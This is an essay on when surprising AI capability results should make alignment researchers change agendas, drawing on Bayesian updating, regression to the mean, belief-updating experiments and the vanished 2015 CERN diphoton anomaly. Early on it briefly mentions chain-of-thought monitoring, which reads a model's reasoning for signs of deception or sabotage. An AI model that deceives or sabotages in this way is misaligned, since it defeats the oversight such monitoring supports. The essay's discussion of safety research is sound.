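# When a surprising AI result should change what alignment researchers work on

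## How much one result can tell a researcher

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody can work on all of it at once, so every person, team and funder in the field chooses which problems to work on and how to prioritize them. These research agendas rest on guesses about what future AI systems will be like and how soon they will arrive. AI systems often do something earlier than researchers expected, and alignment researchers then have to decide whether to drop their projects, reorder them or carry on.

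Different agendas depend on different guesses. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, such as having a second system look for mistakes in the first one's output. It rests on the assumption that finding a flaw with help stays easier than producing flawless work. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, for signs of deception or sabotage. This helps only as long as models need readable text to work through hard problems. Scott Emmons and colleagues studied this condition in a paper listed among Google DeepMind's outputs in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field's agendas. Learning theory is the mathematics of what a training process will produce. It could give firmer guarantees than monitoring, but it probably needs years to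 mature, so its value depends on how much time is left.

Some groups pursue several agendas together. According to the newsletter Import AI (June 2026), Sequent hopes to use learning theory to find which training variables matter, and scalable oversight to decide how far to change each one. A whole field can also divide its people and money among agendas that produce results under different conditions, and this division is called its portfolio.

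Timing matters because methods that work on present systems may fail on stronger ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt: "Once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down." A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AI will reach some stated level, such as automating AI research. People revise their timelines mostly in response to capability results, which are evidence of what an AI system can do. A capability result may be a solved problem, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), or a time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

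### From a result to a change of work

Before changing agenda because of a surprising result, a researcher needs to know whether the result is real, whether it changes the forecast, and whether the new forecast changes which work is best. A researcher can easily update the forecast without reconsidering the work. One commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay about how beliefs about AI should change over time, complained that people who had made the right update were still failing to act differently. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a new forecast always requires different work.

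Here is a case, with invented numbers, where it doesn't. A researcher works on chain-of-thought monitoring and is considering switching to learning theory. The timeline is "short" if AI systems automate AI research within three years, and "long" otherwise. Leverage is how much good a unit of work does if a given timeline is the true one. Monitoring produces something usable within a year, so in this example its leverage is 10 on the short timeline and 4 on the long one. Learning theory takes five years, so its leverage is 0 on the short timeline and 7 on the long one.

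The researcher starts out 30% confident in the short timeline. Monitoring is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and learning theory 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. Then a new system handles far longer tasks than anyone forecast, other teams reproduce the finding, and the researcher reasonably moves to 50%. Monitoring is now worth 7 and learning theory 3.5. Monitoring was already the better choice, so the twenty-point shift widens its lead without changing what the researcher should work on.

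With these numbers, monitoring ranks above learning theory once the probability of the short timeline exceeds about 23%. A result bears on a researcher's choice only if it moves their estimate across that threshold. The same evidence would take a colleague who began at 15% to about 29%, which would give them reason to prefer monitoring. The gain is about 0.8, which may or may not exceed the output lost when a researcher leaves one line of work and learns another. The impact of scientists' papers also falls as they move further from their earlier work, a measured effect called the "pivot penalty". Two people can therefore agree about a result and its strength as evidence, and still be right to respond differently.

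### Why extreme scores shrink

Fraud or a software bug can make a result entirely false, but more often a result is partly real. An extreme score usually reflects both ability and luck, so the next measurement of the same thing tends to be less extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, a guide for epidemiologists, warn that it can make natural variation look like real change. The effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when people follow up only the cases they selected based on the first measurement.

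A simple formula gives the size of the correction. Suppose that the true deviations of AI systems from the trend follow a bell curve centred on zero, with spread (standard deviation) τ, and that measurement adds independent noise with spread σ. Then

$$\text{expected true deviation} = r \times \text{observed deviation}, \qquad r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The fraction r is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences. It is close to 1 when noise is negligible, so the score needs almost no adjustment, and close to 0 when real differences are tiny and the test is noisy, in which case almost any striking score is luck.

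If τ = σ = 5 points and a model scores 20 points above trend, then r = 25/50 = 0.5, and the best estimate of the true deviation is 10 points, half the observed one, even if nobody made a mistake. Under the same assumptions, the uncertainty around that estimate is only about 3.5 points, so the model is almost certainly better than the trend predicted. Regression to the mean is therefore a reason to discount a surprising result, but seldom a reason to ignore it.

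Repeating the measurement helps a good deal. If four independent runs average 20 points above trend, the noise in the average is half that of a single run, r rises to 0.8, and the estimate is 16 points above trend. But averaging reduces only the noise that differs from run to run. If the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, all four runs would share the resulting error, and averaging would not reduce it.

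Headline results need the correction most, because people select them for their size. Suppose ten models are all exactly on trend and are tested with the same 5 points of noise. The average error across the ten is zero, but the highest score will be, on average, nearly 8 points above trend, and people will hear about that one. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to public leaderboards of language models. Among models of equal ability, scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. The paper's method ranks the models again on many random subsets of the test tasks to estimate how much selection has biased a given score. In one example, the correction changes the score by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%.

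That correction is small, much smaller than the one in the invented example above, and it accounts only for chance in which tasks were on the test. Companies also choose which benchmarks to report and how many attempts to allow, and resampling the tasks doesn't correct for those choices. The formula's τ also has to describe all the results that could have reached the reader, including the dull ones, so someone who estimates it from headlines alone will set it too high and correct too little.

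### Bayes' rule and the trend

Suppose the result survives, somewhat reduced. It may be the start of a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress, or it may be one unusually good system on an unchanged trend. Only a trend break would make the systems after this one come sooner too. Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

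The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. The probability of the first hypothesis is the first term of the odds divided by the sum of both terms. For example, *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* converts odds of 3 to 4 into a probability of 3/7, or 43%.

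Suppose a researcher's prior probability that a trend has broken is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The researcher then sees a result that had a 60% chance of occurring if the trend has broken and a 20% chance if it hasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. A second independent result of the same strength raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third raises them to 27 to 9, or 75%.

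So one fairly good piece of evidence more than doubles the researcher's belief in a trend break and still leaves "no break" three times as likely. To get from 10% to 75% in one step, a result would have to be 27 times as probable under a break as without one. Such results exist, but the size of a surprise doesn't by itself make something one of them. What counts is how often results like it turn up when nothing has changed, and for a field that tests many models on many benchmarks the answer may be "fairly often". (People follow Bayes' rule only loosely in practice, and they err in both directions.)

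### When three results are really one

The rise from 10% to 75% required independent results, and AI results are rarely independent. If the second result comes from the same model on a different benchmark, the model will probably beat the trend again whether or not the trend has broken. Suppose the probability is 90% if it has broken and 80% if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, and belief that the trend has broken rises from 25% to 27%, whereas an independent result would have raised it to 50%. A third benchmark of the same kind raises it to 30%. The extra benchmarks help establish that this model is good, but they give almost no information about whether the next one will be.

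Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on their combined precision tends to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, n sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. They are then equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. The decision scientist Anil Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, mentions an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If errors are correlated that strongly, ten sources are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more sources cannot raise that figure above 1.7.

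Benchmarks overlap heavily too. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research institute Epoch AI looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This "general capability" dimension captured about half of it. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, and that pairs drawn from eight benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.82.

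I would not plug that 0.82 into the formula above.

The formula needs the correlation between errors, but benchmark scores also move together because later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer notes that this inflates the figures, and that all these models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and companies tune them to known benchmarks. The shared part of the scores may also be shrinking. On a set of four benchmarks, it fell from 92% to 64% once models specialised in reasoning arrived, although the 64% figure comes from only four models. Still, nineteen records by one model are much closer to one piece of evidence than to nineteen. A similar discount applies to results from two models from the same company, which share much of their data and training method.

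The forecast also depends on why the scores move together. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a surprise in mathematics is also evidence about, say, AI research. In the "contingent" world, developers invest in each ability separately and happen to be investing in all of them at once, so a surprise in mathematics is mainly evidence about mathematics. Epoch AI found a weaker second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as strong at acting as agents and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and took this as slight evidence for the contingent world. An alignment researcher whose plans depend on the automation of AI research should therefore give most weight to a second result that comes from a different developer and a different kind of task.

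### Being surprised in the same direction every time

Bayes' rule also constrains what people can expect to believe later. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the constraint in a 2007 post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

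$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

A researcher's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing a result, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a researcher gives a trend break a 10% chance, and a striking result has a 60% chance under a break and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a striking result is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%. Seeing one raises the researcher's belief to 25%, and not seeing one lowers it to about 5.3%. The weighted average, 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, is the original 10%. The decrease is easy to forget because an unremarkable model release doesn't feel like evidence. A researcher who raises their belief after every striking result but never lowers it after unremarkable ones will end up convinced of a trend break whether or not there is one. Yudkowsky's "Conservation of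 Expected Evidence" gives the example of the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee criticized in 1631, in which both a wicked life and a virtuous one were treated as proof of guilt.

Carlsmith applies the rule to the fear that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. He points out that someone can predict which way they will probably update, as long as their possible updates, weighted by probability, average to zero. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 (hypothetical when Carlsmith wrote) will be frighteningly clever, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They have an 80% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 20% chance of moving down by 32.

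A person's present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but expects to put it at 10% after the next few models come out has inconsistent beliefs.

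If each new AI system were as likely to beat someone's forecast as to fall short of it, the chance of five upward surprises in a row would be one in 32. Someone surprised that often could have had bad luck, but more probably their forecasts are too low, and they should raise them before the sixth system arrives. Carlsmith suspects that such repeated surprises come partly from a gap between what people believe in the abstract and what they feel when they see it firsthand. He had expected language models to improve fast, and was still surprised when he used them. A result that someone had fully expected shouldn't send them looking for a new agenda, however vivid it is.

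One exception, which Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, involves a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so one mile ahead. The passengers should expect, with 80% probability, to see no sign and raise their estimate of the chance of death to 10%, even though they will probably survive. But a passenger who jumps to 50% is reacting to something other than the missing sign. A commenter on the essay raised another exception, citing work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on interest rate forecasts. When the thing being forecast has a slow-moving component, people who update correctly can still look, in hindsight, as if they had erred in one direction for years, because they couldn't tell early on whether a shift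 was lasting or temporary.

None of this justifies keeping an old estimate that now looks wrong. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that once it did, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the rule, he should have thought such a jump less than 50% likely, and he doubts that the evidence in between was strong enough to explain it. In such cases, he advises saying "oops" and moving all the way to the better estimate.

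## Experiments on how people react to signs of change

Bayes' rule determines how much a result should change a belief, and psychologists have measured how far people depart from it. They mostly use balls and cards, because then the experimenter knows the correct answer. People updated too little in some experiments and too much in others, and these findings looked contradictory for decades until later work traced both errors to one habit.

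### Balls from a bin that may have changed

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) gave people a simple task that required telling a trend break from one unusual result. Forty subjects at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before every draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching to a bin of mostly blue balls for the rest of the trial. After each of ten draws, subjects stated the probability that the switch had happened.

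The screen always showed the chance of a switch before each draw, which was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the mix of colors in each bin. The red bin was 60%, 75% or 90% red, and the blue bin had the same percentage of blue. Every subject faced all twelve combinations over 18 trials. Subjects earned more for accurate probabilities, and learned after each trial whether and when the switch had happened.

The correct answer is Bayes' rule with one addition, because a switch can happen between draws. Let *o* be the odds that the switch has already happened, *q* the chance of a switch before the next draw, and *d* the ratio of the commoner colour to the rarer one in each bin. After a blue ball,

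$$\text{new odds} = \frac{o+q}{1-q}\times d$$

and after a red ball the last step is to divide by *d* instead. With 90:10 bins and a 20% chance of a switch, a blue ball on the first draw takes the probability from zero to 69%. With 60:40 bins and a 2% chance, the same ball takes it to 3%, and only after seven blue balls in a row is a switch more likely than not.

Subjects adjusted for these differences, but not enough. When the bins were clearest and switches most frequent, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 points, but it raised it by 12. When the bins were noisiest and switches rarest, it should have raised their estimate by 5.6 points, but it raised it by 2.2. The shortfall in points was much larger in the first condition, as Massey and Wu had predicted. But as a share of the correct change, it was slightly smaller there, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

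Their fitted model is more convincing. It estimates how much weight subjects gave to each number on the screen, where a weight of 1 is correct. The weight on the chance of a switch fell from 1.69 when that chance was 2% to 0.50 when it was 20%. The weight on the difference between the bins fell from 1.78 for 60:40 bins to 0.78 for 90:10 bins. Subjects behaved as if the conditions were more alike than they were.

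Massey and Wu call this "system neglect". People attend to the signal (the ball) and neglect how noisy the system's signals are and how often the system changes. They therefore tend to overreact when change is rare and signals are noisy, and to underreact when change is common and signals are clear. The claim is only about how reactions differ between conditions, and in this first experiment subjects underreacted in eleven of the twelve conditions.

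Random error could produce the same pattern, because someone whose correct answer is close to 100% has little room to overestimate. A second experiment, with 32 students, controlled for this by comparing different sequences that had the same correct answer. For example, three reds and then three blues from 60:40 bins, with a 5% chance of a switch, give a 41% probability that a switch has happened. So does red, red, blue, red, blue, red from 80:20 bins with a 15% chance. Subjects still gave higher estimates in cases like the first, where the sequence of balls suggested a change but the system did not. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons went in the predicted direction.

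In the third experiment, fifty students bet on the colour of the next ball. This time they overreacted overall, changing their bets 42% more often than a perfect reasoner would have, and they guessed right 64% of the time instead of 69%. In the noisiest and most stable condition they first bet on blue, on average, when the chance that a switch had happened was only 11%. In the clearest and most changeable one they waited until it was 90%. (The right moment is when it passes 50%, but a clear signal can jump well past that in one draw, so part of the 90% was unavoidable.)

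Picking a research project is closer to betting on a colour than to stating a probability. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities stay too close to their previous number, whereas people who bet can only keep their choice or switch completely. The same researcher might therefore change their timelines too little and their work too much.

### Where overreaction turns into underreaction

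The bins show that the error depends on the conditions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) measured where the error changes from overinference to underinference. The experimenters told 500 online participants how many spades and diamonds were in a green deck and a purple deck. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the deck was green. If 64% of the green deck is spades and 64% of the purple deck is diamonds, a spade means the deck is 64% likely to be green. The experimenters varied that percentage from barely above 50% to about 95%, and used decks of 337 and 1,665 cards so that nobody could read off the answer.

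Participants overreacted when the correct answer was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Earlier experiments had missed the overreaction because they rarely used such weak evidence. None of 21 papers with comparable designs had tested cases where the correct answer was below 60%.

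A probability of 64% from an even start means a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that fits the answers is

$$\text{perceived } S = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

Someone who followed this curve would treat a likelihood ratio of 1.125, the figure used earlier for a second benchmark record by the same model, as if it were 1.19. They would treat a ratio of 3 as 2.6, and a ratio of 20, about the strongest in the experiment, as 7.6. If they gave a trend break a 10% chance and then saw evidence with a ratio of 20, they should move to 69% but would move only to 46%.

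Augenblick and colleagues explain the curve by saying that people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so their estimates of its strength lean towards the middle. Those estimates are too high for weak news and too low for strong news. In a follow-up with uneven starting odds, people switched from overreacting to underreacting at a signal strength of 68%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. They gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight that records of past games justify, and shots in the last quarter less than two-thirds of the justified weight.

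Outside the laboratory nobody knows the correct probability, so the three economists relied on the rule that a rational person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, weighted by likelihood. It follows that, over time, the squared changes in a belief *p* must on average add up to the fall in its uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*). When a price goes from 50% to 53% and back, the squared changes total 0.0018 but the uncertainty is the same as before. If the squared changes exceed the fall in uncertainty on average, traders are overreacting.

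They applied the test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events and to roughly twenty years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was still far off and too little just before it. For the options, prices stopped moving too much about two weeks before the contracts expired. This evidence is less direct than the card experiment because prices reflect traders' appetite for risk as well as their beliefs, and time remaining is only a stand-in for the strength of the news. But traders lose real money when they are wrong, and their errors followed the same pattern as those of people paid a few dollars to guess about cards.

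People also seem to look for the wrong evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) let participants buy up to three cards before guessing. They bought too many when the cards were nearly uninformative and too few when the cards were worth the price.

### Frequent small revisions

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) followed people as they revised forecasts over months, which neither of the earlier studies did. It used data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. The data covered 515 volunteers who gave probabilities on 481 questions about world politics and could revise them whenever they liked. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at each revision.

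Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which on a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. To avoid circularity, the researchers measured how each person revised forecasts on half the questions and how accurate they were on the other half. A typical untrained forecaster scored 0.36. The predicted score was 0.33 for one who revised by about 10 percentage points at a time and 0.39 for one who revised by about 31. How often people revised had an effect of the same size. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions averaged 0.29, while those who made rare, large ones averaged 0.43.

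Small revisions went with accuracy mainly because good forecasters started close to the right answer and had less far to go. To test whether smaller revisions would help, the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, and slightly larger ones improved them by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Frequent revision was the best predictor of accuracy at the end, though it had no link with the accuracy of first forecasts.

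These volunteers' final forecasts suggest that they slightly underreacted. But under the test that compares movement with uncertainty, their forecasts moved too much, and only the people who made small changes passed. Both findings can be true because someone can change their forecast sharply after every headline and still finish too close to where they began.

About an hour of training made people's revisions 12% smaller, and that reduction accounted for about 29% of the training's benefit. The training included advice to start from how often similar events had happened before. This advice counters system neglect almost directly, since it makes people look at the system before the signal.

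### Which condition AI progress resembles

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying their findings to AI means judging how often the rate of progress changes and how much AI results would differ after a change.

There is a good case that AI news resembles the experiments with noisy bins and rare switches, where people tend to overreact. Headlines are weaker evidence than they look because results are selected for reporting and benchmarks overlap. The outcomes that alignment researchers care about most, such as the automation of AI research, may also be years away, so each day's news resembles news about a share index months before an option expires.

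The argument for the opposite view is that nobody knows *q*, and lasting changes of pace may be fairly common because developers keep changing their training methods and budgets. Forecasters of AI progress revised their forecasts too slowly between 2020 and 2022, as people do when change is more common than they assume. Some results also contain almost no measurement error, such as a mathematical proof that a computer has checked.

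That last point is weaker than it looks.

Massey and Wu's subjects could always see a ball's colour, so a signal was "clear" only in the sense that blue balls were rare in one bin and common in the other. Similarly, a proof can be certainly correct and still be weak evidence of a trend break, if models on the old trend would have found it at about the same time.

The answer also depends on the length of time considered. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a trend break at each notable model release, and twenty such releases a year. Any one release then belongs in the stable condition, but the chance of at least one break during the year is 33%. Weak evidence also adds up. Imagine twenty independent results that all came after a possible break, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for or against it. If twelve favor a break and eight count against it, the combined ratio is about 5 in favor, even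 though no single result justified much reaction.

People are bad at this kind of adding up. Massey and Wu cite work by the psychologists Griffin and Tversky on a coin that lands either 70% heads or 70% tails. Four heads in five flips impresses people more than 32 heads in 60, although the second result is over twice as strong as evidence that the coin favors heads. Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. If AI researchers resemble these subjects, they probably react too much to a single headline result and too little to the year's results taken together. A scheduled review of all the results, including the dull ones, would help with both problems.

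This prediction is tentative. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a newer model of the same biases, in which the usual pattern may not hold when people neglect several features of their evidence at once. Someone reading AI news may well neglect noise, selection and overlap together.

### From students to expert teams

Ability and practice reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. In the card experiment, participants who got all three questions right on a short test of careful reasoning overweighted weak signals less than those who got none right, and participants improved over the rounds. But Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found in *Learning to detect change* that practice helped a good deal in some of the twelve conditions and hardly at all in others, depending heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Alignment researchers get worse feedback than the participants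 in any of these experiments. Students learned within minutes whether the bin had switched, but a forecast about the automation of AI research may take years to resolve.

The 175 "superforecasters" are the closest thing to an expert team in this literature. They were the top 2% of the tournament's volunteers, and they then worked together in small teams. They made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Superforecasters who made smaller changes were still more accurate, but those who revised more often were no longer clearly more accurate, perhaps because the whole group already revised so often. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of research on the same kind of forecasting, reports that teamwork greatly reduces noise. Teamwork should help least when everyone on the team has read the same announcement and made the same mistake about it.

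Professionals don't always behave like the volunteers. Atanasov and colleagues discuss a study of experts who adjusted the output of statistical forecasting models at work. Their small adjustments made the forecasts worse and their large ones made them better, possibly because the experts made the small ones to show they were paying attention. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that small steps may not suit fields where information arrives in a few large pieces, such as clinical drug trials. A major AI model release may be more like a trial result than like a month of political news.

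Researchers also have a stake in the answer, which the students lacked. Massey and Wu suggest that a shopkeeper with a traditional store may recognise the rise of online shopping later than someone who profits from it. Similarly, a researcher whose agenda needs ten more years has a reason to call a striking result a fluke, while one who works on near-term monitoring has a reason to see a break in the trend.

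Finally, students in the betting task could switch between red and blue at no cost. Massey and Wu point out that changing strategy is usually expensive, which can justify acting late. So an alignment researcher who keeps the same project has not necessarily underreacted. To find out, one would have to ask what probability they gave to a trend break before the surprising result and what probability they give it now.

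## The 2015 particle physics anomaly that vanished

The experiments with bins suggest that people overreact when signals are noisy and real changes are rare. Particle physics meets both conditions, because chance excesses in the data are common and new particles are rare. In December 2015, two experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported signs of a particle outside the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Theorists wrote roughly 500 papers on it. Eight months later, more data showed that the particle almost certainly didn't exist.

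The two experiments, ATLAS and CMS, are separate detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. Both teams were looking for collisions that produce two high-energy photons, because some heavy particles can decay into a pair of photons whose energies and directions reveal the particle's mass. Ordinary processes make photon pairs too, but fewer and fewer at higher masses, so a new particle would look like a bump on a smoothly falling curve. On 15 December both teams showed a bump near 750 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit physicists use for mass), six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Franceschini, Giudice and colleagues (2015), in *What is the γγ resonance at 750 GeV?*, put the excess at only about 14 collisions in ATLAS and 10 in CMS.

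### Local and global significance

Physicists express the strength of an excess in standard deviations (σ). Each value corresponds to the probability that ordinary processes alone would produce an excess at least that large. By convention, physicists claim a discovery only at 5σ, where that probability is about 1 in 3.5 million.

Local significance is this calculation for one particular mass and width (the range of masses over which the bump spreads). *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported a local significance of 3.9σ, or about 1 in 20,000. But ATLAS searched every mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV and every width up to 10% of the mass, and a bump anywhere in that range would have attracted attention.

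Global significance allows for this. The ATLAS team simulated the experiment many times with no new particle in it, found the most striking bump in each simulation, and counted how often it was at least as striking as the real one. The answer was 2.1σ, or about 1 in 56. If a search covers N independent places, then

$$p_{\text{global}} = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{local}})^N$$

and the two ATLAS figures imply that N was roughly 370.

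Even the global figure covers only one search. Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CMS, pointed out in Science 2.0's *So, by now we all know it* (2016) that the experiments carry out hundreds. If they ran 100 independent searches with nothing new to find, there would be an 84% chance of at least one reaching 2.1σ globally.

The best reason to take the bump seriously was that two detectors saw it at about the same mass. Once ATLAS had singled out 750 GeV, a CMS excess there needed much less correction for having searched many masses. In December the CMS bump had a local significance of 2.6σ, about 1 in 200, though this fell to 2.0σ, about 1 in 44, at the larger width that the ATLAS data favoured. By June, after adding more data, CMS reported 3.4σ locally and 1.6σ globally in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2016), and wrote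 that it needed more data to determine the cause. Dorigo thought the agreement less impressive than it looked, because the experiments' managers talk to each other when something interesting appears.

These figures give only the probability of the bump if there is no new particle, so none of them is a likelihood ratio. Fowlie (2016), in *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess*, calculated the ratio for the ATLAS data available at the height of the excitement and found that the bump was about 7.7 times as probable with a new particle as without one. That is far less dramatic than "1 in 20,000", mainly because a new particle could have had any mass in the range, so a bump at 750 GeV was improbable even if one existed. The ratio depends on prior assumptions about the particle. It rose to about 40 under assumptions that favoured a heavy, wide particle, though Fowlie considered those assumptions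 somewhat dishonest. The calculation left out the CMS data, which might have raised the ratio.

Someone who had given such a particle a 1% chance should therefore have moved to about 7%, or to 29% with the higher ratio.

On 5 August 2016, both teams presented new data at a conference in Chicago, and the excess near 750 GeV had disappeared, an extreme case of regression to the mean. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) reported no excess there in nearly four times as much data as CMS had in 2015. When the team combined both years, the local significance fell from 2.9σ to 0.8σ. According to Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016), the theorist Matthew Buckley said that a real particle would have raised the combined significance above 4σ. ATLAS also found no significant excess in its 2016 data,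 and Fowlie's ratio for all the ATLAS data fell to about 0.7, which slightly disfavours a new particle. *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2017) later reported no significant deviation in eleven times the original data.

### Predicting the number of papers

Theorists had written hundreds of papers on the anomaly before August. Alessandro Strumia, one of Franceschini's co-authors, showed a running count in his slides for a July 2016 talk, *A γγ resonance at 750 GeV?*: 10 papers by 16 December, 101 by 25 December, 212 by 1 February and 411 by 1 June.

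Physicists call this kind of rush "ambulance chasing", and Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, tried to predict its course. Backović modeled the number of papers each day as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent events that arrive at some average rate. Sums of Poisson variables are also Poisson, so the total number of papers to date is too, with a mean equal to the sum of the daily rates. Backović assumed that the daily rate only falls, because people lose interest and the unused ideas run out.

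In the simplest version, the rate on day *t* is *a*/*t*, so the expected total after *T* days is *a* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*). This sum is the harmonic number *H*(*T*). A second parameter, *b*, absorbs the effect of weekends and holidays and improves the fit to the early days:

$$\text{expected papers by day } T = a\,H(bT)$$

The total number of papers keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and eventually each doubling of the elapsed time adds about the same number. In another version, the rate falls exponentially and the total levels off. That version fitted completed episodes better on the whole but made worse forecasts, because its predicted total tended to level off soon after the data ended.

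Both versions fitted nine rushes between 2007 and 2015, with two parameters chosen separately for each rush. One followed the OPERA experiment's 2011 report of neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and ended after about 190 days when the team revealed an experimental error. Another followed the BICEP2 telescope's 2014 report of apparent gravitational waves from the early universe. About 320 days later, a joint analysis with the Planck satellite team showed that the BICEP2 team had underestimated the effect of dust in our galaxy.

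Forecasting is a harder test than fitting past episodes, which is fairly easy because a model with two parameters can match many curves that rise and then flatten. From the first 50 days of data, Backović predicted 271 ± 33 papers on the 750 GeV excess by 1 June, where 33 is about two standard deviations. Strumia's count for that date was 140 higher than the predicted 271.

Backović and Strumia counted different sets of papers, however. Backović counted papers on the preprint server arXiv that cited the original ATLAS note. Strumia's database search also included papers that didn't cite the note but had "digamma" (a nickname for the particle), "750 GeV" or "diphoton" in the title. Backović's forecasts of 271 papers for 1 June and 304 for 1 September imply a curve that passes through about 180 on 1 February, when Strumia counted 212. If Strumia's count stayed larger in the same proportion,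 the 1 June forecast corresponds to about 320 papers on his definition. The difference in definitions would then account for about 50 of the 140-paper gap, leaving about 90.

Much of the rest probably came from a conference in March, where the experimental teams presented updated analyses. The flow of papers then picked up again. Backović had said that his forecast assumed no significant announcements in the meantime, so the miss doesn't refute his model. It does expose a weakness, because news can revive interest and in the model interest can only decline.

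### The argument over the theorists

Critics could argue that physicists had an incentive to write about the excess even if they thought the particle very unlikely to exist, because their papers would be cited by the hundreds that followed either way. Backović thought physicists' motives were mostly scientific, but noted that success in the field depends heavily on citation counts. Nine days after the announcement, the theorist Adam Falkowski was already complaining of "citation fishing" in *750 and what next* (2015), a post on his blog Resonaances. Dorigo wrote that even the most respected theorists had dropped their other work to join in. If each of the 500 papers took one person two months, they took more than 80 years of work in total, much of it on variations of the same few ideas.

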